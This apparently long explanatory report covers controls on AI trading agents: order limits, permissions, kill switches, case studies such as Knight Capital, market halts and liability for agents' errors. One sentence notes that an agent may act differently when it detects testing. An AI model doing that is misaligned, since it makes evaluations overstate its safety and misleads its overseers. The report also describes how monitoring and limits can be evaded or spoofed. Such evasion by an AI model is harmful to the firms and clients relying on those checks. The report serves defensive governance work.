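Shajari built the prototype on an open-source trading project called AI Hedge Fund and connected it to a simulated broker. All 48 trading tests passed. They covered the refusal of unlisted actions, a model replacement, the untested market, the two policies, the dashboard change, and an out-of-date order. The software refused the out-of-date order without contacting the broker.

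Since Shajari designed the approach and wrote both the code and the tests, the results show only that the program follows its rules, not that a firm would choose the right rules or that the list of dependencies is complete. For example, if nobody has recorded that the strategy relies on easy trading in small companies' shares, a collapse in that trading will not reduce the agent's authority.

The tests also supplied each market change directly, so they did not measure how long a firm would take to notice one. If an agent sends a $10,000 order every minute and the firm's monitoring takes ten minutes to recognise a crisis, about $100,000 of orders will go out under the old limits. A new version number can't stop an order the broker has already accepted unless the broker checks that number too, and the tests included no outside broker.

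An attacker could also feed the mechanism false signs of trouble to keep an agent's authority low and invalidate its pending orders, perhaps while the firm urgently needs to sell. Shajari suggests responding at once to proof of tampering and corroborating vaguer signals first, but has not tested that advice against an attacker.

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, so evidence that is valid and applicable could still overstate how well it will behave with real money. Shajari's model does not cover this.

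A firm could combine the two designs, using Shajari's method to work out the limits in force at a given moment and single-use tokens like those of Gong and colleagues to make sure each order obeys them. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

### Checks on each order

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Trading firms used them on ordinary algorithms long before AI agents, and they work the same way whether a person or a program produced the order.

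| Control | Example of a rule | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Refuse to buy at more than 3% above the last trade | Offering $150 for a $105 share |
| Order size | Refuse any order above $100,000 | An extra zero |
| Position | Refuse any order that would take a holding above $5 million | Hundreds of normal-looking orders in the same direction |
| Loss | Refuse new risk once the day's loss reaches $50,000 | Buying more and more of a falling share |
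| Message rate | Refuse more than ten new or changed orders a second | A loop that sends the same order again and again |

A market order has no price to check against a price limit, so the software has to convert it into a limit order or refuse it. The Trading Governance Profile has limits for order value, position, exposure, daily loss and the number of orders, but none for price, so a firm that adopted it would need to add a price limit.

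The rule's comparison price also matters. In a thinly traded share, the last trade may be the agent's own purchase. If each order pays 3% more than the one before, ten orders can push the price up by 34% without breaking the rule. Also comparing each order with the day's opening price would stop this after the first few orders.

A loss rule should count losses on shares the agent still holds, or the agent can avoid the limit by never selling. It should also allow orders that reduce the position, since blocking every order would trap the client in the losing trade. For the same reason, a limit on messages should not block cancellations. These checks don't close existing positions, which is a harder task.

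### How 300 small orders become $30 million

A limit on the size of each order does not limit the total of all orders. Suppose a fund lets an agent place orders of up to $100,000, and a fault makes it place ten $100,000 orders for the same stock every second. Every order passes the size check. After 30 seconds, the agent has sent 300 orders and built a position of $30 million.

Now suppose the fund adds a cumulative limit of $5 million. The 50th order brings the total to $5 million, and the software refuses the 51st. The fault is still there, but the fund's exposure stops growing after five seconds, at a sixth of what it would be without the limit.

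This works only if the software counts orders toward the limit when it sends them. If it waits for the broker to confirm each purchase, and confirmations take two seconds, the agent will have sent 70 orders by the time the 50th confirmation arrives, and the position will reach $7 million. If an order fails, the software should stop counting it.

Approval thresholds have the same weakness, since an agent can split one large purchase into orders too small to need approval. A firm that wants a person to review large positions has to apply the threshold to the total position rather than to each order.

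Borrowing can get around a cumulative limit if the fund counts only the cash the agent spends. If the broker lends a dollar for every dollar the fund puts in, the agent can buy $10 million of shares with $5 million of cash, and a 20% fall in the price loses $2 million instead of $1 million. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, can increase the exposure much more. If the fund has to deposit only 5% of a contract's value, $5 million of deposits controls $100 million of assets, and a 5% fall in their price would lose the whole deposit.

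The limit should therefore apply to the full market value of what the agent controls, including anything it bought with borrowed money. Shajari also keeps the credit a broker offers separate from the agent's permission to use it. A broker may offer to lend the account a large sum, but if the mandate forbids borrowing, the software rejects any order that needs a loan.

Even a limit on full market value fails if it applies to each account separately. The agent can build $5 million in each of two accounts, and with six accounts it is back at $30 million. If the accounts are at different brokers, no broker has a record of the whole position. The same thing can happen when a fund runs several agents, each with its own sensible limit.

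The remedy is to keep one running total for the whole fund and send every order from every account through the program that keeps it. Gong and colleagues similarly require a check on every path by which an agent could move money. A fund can arrange this for accounts it controls, but a private investor who links agents to accounts at two brokers probably can't. For that investor, the most dependable limit is the amount of money in each account, provided neither account allows borrowing.

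### Permissions that expire, stop and shrink

An expiry date limits the damage when someone forgets to withdraw a permission or the withdrawal doesn't get through. Suppose an agent sends a $100,000 order every minute and the firm revokes its permission at the start of the trading day, but a network fault loses the message. If the permission lasts five minutes, the agent can send at most about $500,000 of orders. If it lasts all day, the agent can send $39 million over six and a half hours, unless another limit stops it. However, the agent has to renew short permissions constantly, and a failure in the renewal system stops legitimate trading.

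Revocation is harder when several checking programs keep their own copies of the rules. A program that relies on a copy from ten minutes ago will accept a permission that the firm withdrew five minutes ago. Shajari proposes a maximum age for each copy. If a checking program can't confirm that its copy is recent enough, it refuses the order or requests a fresh decision. Gong and colleagues say that their tests left out, among other things, the speed of revocation and the treatment of tokens already issued.

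Under Ferreira's rule, authority may shrink but never grow when one agent passes a permission to another. The software therefore allows only the assets on every list in the chain and applies the lowest amount limit and the earliest expiry.

Suppose the saver's agent may trade index funds up to $6,000 until Friday. It passes part of the task to a tax agent, which may only sell, up to $2,000, until Wednesday. If the tax agent tries to let a third agent sell up to $5,000 until Saturday, the third agent's limit is still $2,000 until Wednesday. When the saver revokes the first permission, the other two must end too, so each needs a reference to the permission it came from.

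Limiting each helper's permission does not limit their combined trading. If the saver's agent gives three helpers a $6,000 limit each, no helper has more authority than the agent, but together they could trade $18,000. To keep the total within $6,000, the agent would have to divide that amount among them, or all the helpers' orders would have to count towards one shared total. Shajari's sample mandate allows one step of delegation, but the prototype did not test delegation.

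### What gets through

All these controls compare an order with a limit, so they cannot establish whether the trade is a good idea. An agent could keep the saver exactly at 60/40 even when the saver needs all the money in March. It could also buy and sell the same $5 million of shares 20 times in a day without exceeding the position limit, wasting $40,000 at a cost of 0.02% per trade. Gong and colleagues leave the suitability of trades, the quality of prices and market abuse to separate monitoring, because a firm can often judge these only from patterns or afterwards.

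Limits that reset each day are particularly weak against slow losses. Under a 3% daily loss limit, an agent that loses 2.9% every day never triggers it, but after 20 trading days it has lost about 44% of the account. An additional monthly loss limit would catch this.

A control can work as designed and still fail if its data are wrong. Suppose a faulty feed gives a price of $10 for a share that trades at $100. The agent proposes a market order to buy 10,000 shares, the software calculates a value of $100,000, and the order passes a $100,000 limit although it will cost $1 million. Converting it into a limit order near the wrong price would prevent the purchase, but a sale would still go through, because buyers would pay more than $10. A rule that data must be less than 30 seconds old doesn't help if the feed is fresh and wrong. The firm needs to check orders against a second source of prices,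 separate from the agent's. A signature on the data proves who supplied them and that nobody has altered them since, but the supplier may have been wrong.

People can also widen the limits. The agent may be unable to touch the checking program, but somebody at the firm has to be able to update it, and that person has more real authority than any trader. Gong and colleagues would require different people to propose and approve changes to the controls, as with transactions. For a large increase, they suggest more approvers and a waiting period. These measures would make it harder for one employee to change a system secretly, as the SEC alleges happened at Two Sigma. They offer less protection against a committee that agrees to every reasonable request, and Gong and colleagues note that valid approvals do not prove that the approvers understood the change.

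A firm could counter the slow widening of limits by making every increase temporary. If a higher limit lapses after 30 days unless someone renews it, whoever wants to keep it has to justify it each month.

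## Can people take control back in time?

Limits and expiring permissions slow the growth of a loss, but a person or another program still has to end it. Switching off the agent does only part of that job, because the fund may still hold shares it never wanted and may have nobody who can do the agent's work the next morning.

### Six steps against the clock

Taking control back involves six steps. The times below are for an invented fund whose agent has started buying shares by mistake.

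| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the agent's trading is wrong, not just unusual | 5 minutes |
| Decide | Reach someone who has the power to stop it and is willing to use it | 4 minutes |
| Stop new orders | Block the agent's route to the market | 1 minute |
| Cancel open orders | Withdraw the orders that nobody has filled yet | 2 minutes |
| Unwind | Close or offset the positions the agent has built | Hours |
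| Carry on | Do the agent's ordinary work some other way | Days or weeks |

The fund can reclaim its authority only if these steps take less time than its losses take to pass the amount it has decided to tolerate. Say the agent adds $4 million of unwanted shares a minute, unwinding costs 1.5% of the position, and the fund tolerates a loss of $0.5 million:

largest exposure = $0.5 million ÷ 0.015 = $33.3 million

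time available = $33.3 million ÷ $4 million a minute = 8.3 minutes

The position keeps growing until someone has cancelled the open orders, which takes 12 minutes at this fund. By then the fund holds $48 million of shares and loses $720,000 selling them, so it fails the test. It could pass with the same staff by capping the agent's purchases at just under $2.8 million a minute, which would keep 12 minutes of buying below $33.3 million. It could also pass by responding faster. If an automatic alert let staff notice the problem within one minute, and the trader on duty could stop the agent in another minute without asking anyone, the whole response would take five minutes and the loss would be $300,000.

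The 1.5% unwinding cost is the least reliable number in the calculation. The percentage usually rises as the position grows, because each sale lowers the price for the next one. At 3%, the fund would have 4.2 minutes instead of 8.3. Prices can also fall for unrelated reasons while the fund sells. If it sets aside $200,000 of its tolerance for that, $300,000 remains for unwinding, which leaves five minutes at 1.5%.

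People who can't respond quickly need a loss limit that works without them. A saver whose agent trades overnight may not look at the account for eight hours. If the account holds $5,000 and can't borrow, and the saver can bear to lose all of it, the balance is a sufficient limit. If the saver can bear to lose only $500, an automatic limit has to stop the agent before it loses more.

At the invented advisory desk, the managers could switch off the assistant in a minute, but they would then need months to hire an analyst, restore the feed from the custodian and relearn how to plan withdrawals. Meanwhile, some client would need money nearly every week.

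### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented failure to stop a trading system in time involved no AI. It happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC describes it in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

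Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one SMARS feature, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

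From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth Power Peg started up without its counter and kept sending small orders for customers who already had their shares.

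Knight had received 212 customer orders of this kind. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

These figures imply that Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, which trading at that pace would exceed in under a second, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Another trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

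The SEC's findings explain why stopping took so long. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so the old code ran there too.

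People could easily repeat that last mistake with an AI agent. Going back to the previous version is a natural reaction to a bad update, but it helps only if that version still works in current conditions. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A simple rule such as "disconnect if the account passes its limit, and look for the cause afterwards" would have made most of the decision for them, though someone would still have had to notice that the account had passed its limit.

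Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

An AI agent's mistakes may be harder to recognize than Knight's. Filling the same order thousands of times is plainly a fault once someone sees it. An agent that has misread the news might place a few hundred sensible-looking orders, each with a written reason, and staff could spend most of their 8.3 minutes wondering whether the orders reflected something they had missed.

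### What a kill switch leaves undone

A kill switch stops a system from sending orders and cancels those still open. It works best at the firm's connection to the broker, or at the broker itself, because a switch inside the agent's own software depends on the software that has gone wrong. Staff need a separate route to the market, or the switch will also stop them from trading to fix the problems the agent has left.

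Switching off one copy of an AI agent may not stop everything it has started, because it may have recruited other agents or set up tasks that run every morning. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton points out that a system spread across many cloud services often has no single physical off switch. He suggests withdrawing its access to banks, card networks and payment systems instead. An agent that can't pay for anything can't do much in the economy, and authorities could restore its access if their fears turned out to be exaggerated.

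Denton has public authorities in mind, and the blog gives its writers' own views, not the Bank's. A firm can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by cancelling the agent's login at the broker instead of trying to find every copy of the agent.

A cancellation may also arrive after another trader has accepted the order, in which case the trade stands. The firm therefore has to ask its broker for a list of completed trades before it knows what it owns. If it sold more than it owned, it would end up with a short position.

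Someone then has to decide how fast to unwind the position. Selling $33.3 million of shares within ten minutes might cost 1.5%, or $500,000. Spreading the sale over a day might cost 0.3%, or $100,000, but an ordinary 1% price move that day could raise or lower the total by up to $333,000. The agent that built the position is a poor choice for this decision. The fund could write down in advance who makes it and how long they may hold the unwanted position.

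### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system halfway through a task can leave its owner worse off than letting it finish. A fund's agent might buy $20 million of shares and then sell futures of the same value to limit the fund's losses if the market falls. If the fund uses a kill switch between the two trades, a 2% fall costs it $400,000, most of the loss it is willing to accept, even though the switch worked as designed. A switch with a setting that allows only trades that reduce risk avoids this, provided the software can recognise them.

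A halt can also hurt other traders. Some systems make money by continuously offering to buy and sell, and other people rely on those offers when they need to trade quickly. If one of these systems stops, the others usually make enough offers to replace it, but if many stop together, sellers lose those buyers when they need them most.

Something like this happened during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the inquiry by the SEC and the American futures regulator, a fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The algorithm set its pace by trading volume and ignored price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the algorithm sell faster.

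At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and futures prices soon began to recover.

Individual shares did worse. Many firms' own safety systems had paused their trading because prices were moving so strangely, and staff needed time to check whether their data was correct. Other firms withdrew or offered much worse prices. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at least 60% away from the shares' prices minutes earlier, some at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

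Each firm that paused was probably being prudent, since a firm should not trade on data it cannot trust. But when firms pause separately, anyone who still has to sell finds fewer buyers. A pause by the exchange avoids this by stopping every trader in that market for the same few seconds.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

The cost of reversing a payment to a stranger can be 100% of the sum, not 1.5%. If the fund's agent were sending $4 million a minute and the fund could recover none of it, losses would pass $0.5 million after 7.5 seconds, too soon for anyone to notice the fault and decide what to do.

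Whether a payment can be reversed depends on how the money was sent. A customer can dispute a card payment and often get the money back. An instant bank transfer is usually final, though the sender's bank may try to recover the money from the receiving bank. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, nobody can simply cancel a payment once the network has confirmed it. The issuers of some stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, can freeze tokens in a particular account, but someone has to persuade the issuer to do so before the tokens are moved again.

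Blockchains also make it harder to withdraw authority. Anyone who has an account's secret key can spend from it, and a firm that has let an agent see the key can't undo that disclosure. If the agent misbehaves or is hacked, the firm has to move the money to an account with a new key before the agent or hacker does. It is safer to leave the key with the separate software that checks the agent's proposals.

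Denton argues that authorities would keep some control over agents that use cryptocurrency, because agents mostly have to exchange it for ordinary money before they can buy much. The companies that exchange it could refuse. Refusing might deter a thief or trap the money, but it would not necessarily return the money to the saver.

A firm can hold each payment before release to give itself time to intervene that the payment system doesn't provide. If every payment to a new recipient waits an hour, and the firm needs 12 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, no bad payment to a new recipient leaves. The hold doesn't help if the firm discovers the fault two weeks later, when the recipient's invoice fails to match. Delays annoy suppliers who need money today, so most firms would hold only large payments and those to new recipients.

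### When another company runs the model

An outage at an outside provider can stop a firm's agent at any moment, even halfway through a hedge. A fund might find at eleven in the morning that its agent has stopped responding while $30 million of positions are open.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the October survey, outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those the firms considered most important. Three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships with cloud and computing providers, and three accounted for 54% of those with companies that sell access to AI models. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

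The Bank of England said in November that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

A contract with a second AI provider offers less protection if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. The second model may also respond differently to the same instructions, and the firm would discover those differences during an emergency. Under Shajari's approach, evidence about the first model would not justify giving the second one the same authority. The firm could test the second model beforehand and repeat the tests whenever either model changes, but this costs about as much as maintaining two agents.

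In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild core systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them (Breeden, 2026). She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during a disruption, citing a Ukrainian scheme from 2022. Her concern was cyberattacks, but a bank that had lost its AI provider for a week would need similar arrangements.

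### Keeping the ability to take over

A firm can check whether it would pass the time test by running the same kind of switch-off drill as the company with the cash agent and having a colleague time each step. Five drills might take 5, 6, 7, 8 and 14 minutes. The average is eight minutes, just inside the fund's limit of 8.3, but the slowest drill is well over it. At $4 million a minute, the fund would trade $56 million of shares in 14 minutes and lose $840,000. It should therefore find out what delayed its slowest drills. For example, the only person with the password may have been away.

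Drills can also cause losses. In October 2011 Knight spent a weekend testing its disaster recovery plans with made-up data. On Monday morning one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices to the market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a check of the test data to its list for future drills and restricted that desk's system, but the SEC criticised it for not asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. At the end of a drill, someone should confirm that every system is back on live data, and the firm should share the lessons with desks that took no part.

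The staff who take over must be able to do the work, and the workload must be small enough for them to handle. If an agent manages 400 positions and the firm has two traders who can each look after 40, the firm should decide in advance which of the other 320 to hold, which to hedge with a single index future, and which to close. If closing that last group would take a week, the agent's book is larger than the firm can take back, and the firm should either train more traders or let the agent hold less.

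Keeping traders skilled enough to take over from an agent is harder than keeping a list of phone numbers. The Polish doctors whose detection rates fell after their clinics adopted AI still did the examinations themselves, and traders who only watch an agent get less practice than those doctors did. Like the clerk at the company with the cash agent, each trader could do part of the work by hand one day a month, and the firm could compare the results with the agent's. The firm would lose some money when the agent is better, and could treat that loss as the cost of keeping its traders skilled.

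A simpler program can do some of the work in the meantime. It might restore the saver's 60/40 split once a quarter, or only hedge what a fund already holds. It will earn less than the agent on most days. The firm should choose one that is easy to understand and runs without the agent's model, data feed or cloud provider. The firm also needs to retest it regularly, because even simple code can fail when nobody checks it, as the old Power Peg code did.

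Few problems call for the most drastic response at once, so a firm can shut down in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may still do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink | Trade at a tenth of its usual size | Small losses that nobody can explain |
| Reduce only | Close positions or complete hedges | Staff doubt the agent's judgement, but its orders go out correctly |
| Hand over | Nothing, while the simpler program manages the positions | The provider has an outage or replaces the model |
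| Hard stop | Nothing, and staff block its access and cancel its open orders | Runaway orders, or signs that someone has hijacked the agent |

Staff should be able to start at any stage. "Reduce only" might be the right first step for an agent that has bought too much of one share, but a case like Knight, where each minute of delay added about $148 million of positions, calls for the hard stop. The firm can trigger the hard stop automatically, for example when orders arrive at ten times the usual rate, and leave the gentler stages to people.

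### Stopping a whole market

A firm can pass its own test and still fail to take back control in time, because the cost of unwinding depends on what other traders are doing. If ten funds use similar agents and all need to sell the same shares at once, the invented fund's cost of unwinding might rise from 1.5% to 6%. Its tolerable exposure would then fall to $8.3 million, and it would have about two minutes to intervene instead of 8.3.

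Herding happens when traders move together because they copy one another or respond in the same way to the same signals. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse. In November 2026, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reported a warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that AI trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

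Later that month the full committee warned that widespread use of autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks this could happen even if every system does what its owner intended. It also thinks agents have only limited use in the most important financial functions for now, and wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

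Whether AI agents would herd seems to depend on how they work. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a 2026 paper by Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti of the European Central Bank, who simulated investors deciding whether to pull money out of a fund. Some used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that worked. These investors tended to act in unison, and sometimes rushed to withdraw when the fund's condition did not justify it. Others were large language models, which reasoned about what the rest would do and reached different conclusions. This led to partial withdrawals that were harder to predict.

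This is only slightly reassuring about agents built on language models. Investors in the simulation made one kind of decision, while trading agents react to prices that their own orders have moved. Agents may also disagree less than the simulated investors did if firms buy from the same few providers and give their agents similar instructions.

The Bank is studying this with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), still under way in June 2026, puts agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The aims listed on its poster include comparing these agents with programs that follow simple rules, finding out what makes their behaviour correlated, watching what happens under stress, and trying out interventions.

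Breeden said in her June speech that this kind of work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* is accurate but incomplete, because she raised this as a question for research and did not propose a switch. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reported that Governor Andrew Bailey wrote in September, about AI in general, that "credible points of intervention" should come before regulation.

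Some stock markets already halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice ended trading for the day. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading halted. AI agents that knew the threshold might do the same thing faster.

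A switch that stopped only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but it might do more harm than good. A falling market might have 100 orders to sell and 80 to buy. If agents placed 60 of the sell orders and 20 of the buy orders, stopping them would leave 40 sell orders and 60 buy orders, which should steady the price. If they placed 30 of the sell orders and 50 of the buy orders, stopping them would leave 70 sell orders and 30 buy orders, and the fall would get worse. Regulators would need to find out within minutes which case they were in.

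Regulators would also need to know which orders came from agents. Exchanges see which firm sent an order, and often an identifier for the algorithm, but not necessarily whether a language model made the decision or whose instructions it was following. According to Business Quarter, firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without that information, a regulator could stop faulty agents only by stopping the firms behind them or halting the whole market.

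## Who answers for what the system did, and what proof is needed?

Suppose a saver wants an AI agent to put $30,000 into a world share fund. The agent confuses the fund's ticker, the short code that identifies a security on an exchange, with a similar one, and buys shares in a small mining company instead. By the time she notices, the shares have fallen 40%, and she sells them for $18,000. The agent has no money of its own, so a person or a company must bear the $12,000 loss. Who bears it depends on who ran the agent, what they had promised her, and what anyone can still prove about the order.

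### Why software is not an agent in law

Common law, the law that judges build up case by case, has long had rules for people who act for others. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide, gives the standard American definition of agency, in which a principal shows that they want someone to act on their behalf and under their control, and that person consents. A human stockbroker who agrees to act for a client meets this definition, so the broker's purchases bind the client and the broker owes the client loyalty and care.

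Software can't consent, owe a duty, or pay damages for breaking one. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes the conclusion of Deborah DeMott, a Duke law professor who wrote *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), that AI agents don't have the legal capacity an agency relationship requires. English law seems to lead to the same result. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *AI and agency law* (2025) explains that agency there is a relationship between two persons, and that the agent needs the legal capacity to act.

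A firm might not escape liability by arguing that its software isn't its agent. After its chatbot invented a refund policy, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. Better Markets concludes that a company becomes liable when it gives an AI the authority to act and a customer who relies on that authority is harmed.

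Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to use existing law on agency, product liability, and contracts, along with statutes that assign responsibility to a particular party. Agency law still matters because a firm's employees are its agents, even though its software isn't.

### The same bad trade in three settings

In a managed portfolio, the saver has a contract with a licensed firm and never deals with the software. The firm agreed to follow a strategy that doesn't include small mining companies. The saver can prove the breach with the agreement and her account statement, without finding out how the assistant works, so the firm should restore the $12,000. It may then claim against the company that supplied the assistant. If their contract caps damages at a year's fees of $5,000, the firm bears the other $7,000. The adviser who approved the trade may lose her job, but she probably won't have to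 pay the client, because firms generally answer for what employees do in their jobs.

Suppose instead that the saver uses an agent in her broker's app, built on an outside company's model, and types "put $30,000 into a world share fund". The broker chose to offer the agent, so the Air Canada case helps her. But the broker has better defences than the portfolio manager had. It can argue that she was directing her own investments, that its terms warned of mistakes, and that she had switched off the option to approve each order. If she did approve an order that showed the mining company's name, a court might divide the loss. If the court put a quarter of the blame on her, she would recover $9,000. Her exact words also matter. If she had typed "find me something promising in mining", the same purchase would have been her own choice.

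The legal role of the model's developer is harder to define. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee calls the developers who design and market agents "shadow principals". They have a lasting influence over what an agent does but fit no existing category of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that agency law treats each link in a chain as one principal and one agent, but trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves.

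In the third setting, the saver builds the agent herself from a rented model and a free tool that looks up tickers, and connects it to her brokerage account. The broker receives a valid order through a login she authorised, so she has to pay for the shares. She could try to recover the money from the model's developer, whose terms probably exclude trading losses, or from the tool's author, who may be a volunteer. American product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it offers little to someone who has lost only money. A lawsuit might also cost more than $12,000, so she will probably bear the loss.

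Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reprints the abstract of a legal article by Rajagopalan that similarly sorts deployments by whether one firm builds and deploys the agent or separate, known companies do. When more companies are involved, more of them can blame one another.

There is a good case for placing the loss on whoever can most easily prevent the mistake. *Governing AI Agents* argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A fine would not deter the model, so it has to fall on someone who can change the system. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software engineering can constrain an AI agent, perhaps more strongly than the law disciplines a human one. A list of permitted securities, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the mining purchase in all three settings. The broker can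 add such a list for every customer at once, and most customers wouldn't think to ask for one.

### A loss without a culprit

Compensation for harm often depends on fault, so a court asks whether someone acted unreasonably and could have foreseen the damage. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, explains that AI systems make these rules harder to apply because they weaken the direct link between what people intend and what the system does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may do harm that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either one.

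The ticker mistake could fall into this gap. Perhaps the engineers tested the agent thoroughly, the broker explained its limits, and the saver gave a clear instruction. If nobody was careless, a rule based on fault leaves the saver with the loss.

Under strict liability, a firm must compensate people for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Better Markets expects courts to reach something close to this for AI agents, especially after a major failure. A broker could afford it in this case. If one order in 10,000 goes wrong in this way and costs $12,000, the average cost is $1.20 per order, which the broker could add to its fees, while an individual saver has no similar way to spread the loss.

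Rules that require intent, such as those against fraud, are harder to apply to software. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law has never treated intent as a simple report of someone's inner state. Courts routinely infer it or attribute it to people and companies, so these rules can still apply when a system has no mind. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using evidence of how an AI system operated to trace the fault of the people behind it. Suppose a firm rewards its agent for trading volume and ignores warnings that the agent is trading with itself to move prices. If the firm kept records of the reward and the warnings, those records are evidence about its managers.

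### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and found that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

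Memex, a blog that carries John Naughton's newspaper columns, names the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight, and the safety driver of an Uber test car as people in this position. The Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself for hours at a time.

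The adviser in month 18 of the invented case is in a similar position. If her client complains about the $80,000 bond sale, the log will show her name next to "approved", but not the names of the managers who left the analyst's post empty and cancelled the feed from the custodian. She did have a choice and could have protested months earlier. But if the firm dismisses her and changes nothing else, the next adviser will approve the same kind of sale.

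### Would one accountable manager solve it?

Many firms respond to these problems by naming one manager who answers for the system, and some supervisors already require named managers for parts of a firm's business. Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years, from Roman associations to modern corporations, nonhuman legal persons acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. AI agents have practical power but no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person fills that role for them.

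Naming a manager closes part of the responsibility gap. The client has someone to complain to, and the manager can't blame the software. Because she knows this in advance, she has a reason to insist on better tests. But the appointment doesn't establish who was at fault, and the firm still has to come up with the $12,000. It also doesn't help the saver who built her own agent, since no firm was running it.

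The manager herself may become a moral crumple zone. Suppose the advisory firm had named a manager in month 1, and in month 16 the head of operations had cancelled the custodian feed without asking her. She would answer for an assistant whose proposals she had no independent way to check. The firm can fairly hold her responsible only if it lets her stop the assistant without permission and veto changes to its model, limits and data. If she had been given that power and had agreed to the cancellation to save $30,000 a year, she would deserve a good part of the blame for the bond sale.

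Even a manager with these powers depends on what the firm records. The SEC alleges that a developer at Two Sigma secretly altered trading models. A manager there could have signed every review in good faith without learning of the changes.

### The verifiability gap

Han supplies the most detailed account of what an accountable person needs to be able to prove. For any single decision:

verifiability gap = verification required − verification available

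There is no gap if the available verification meets the requirement. The requirement rises with the authority the system used and varies from one check to another. A client may accept a one-page account of last week's trade, while a supervisor six months later may want the firm to reconstruct the whole decision.

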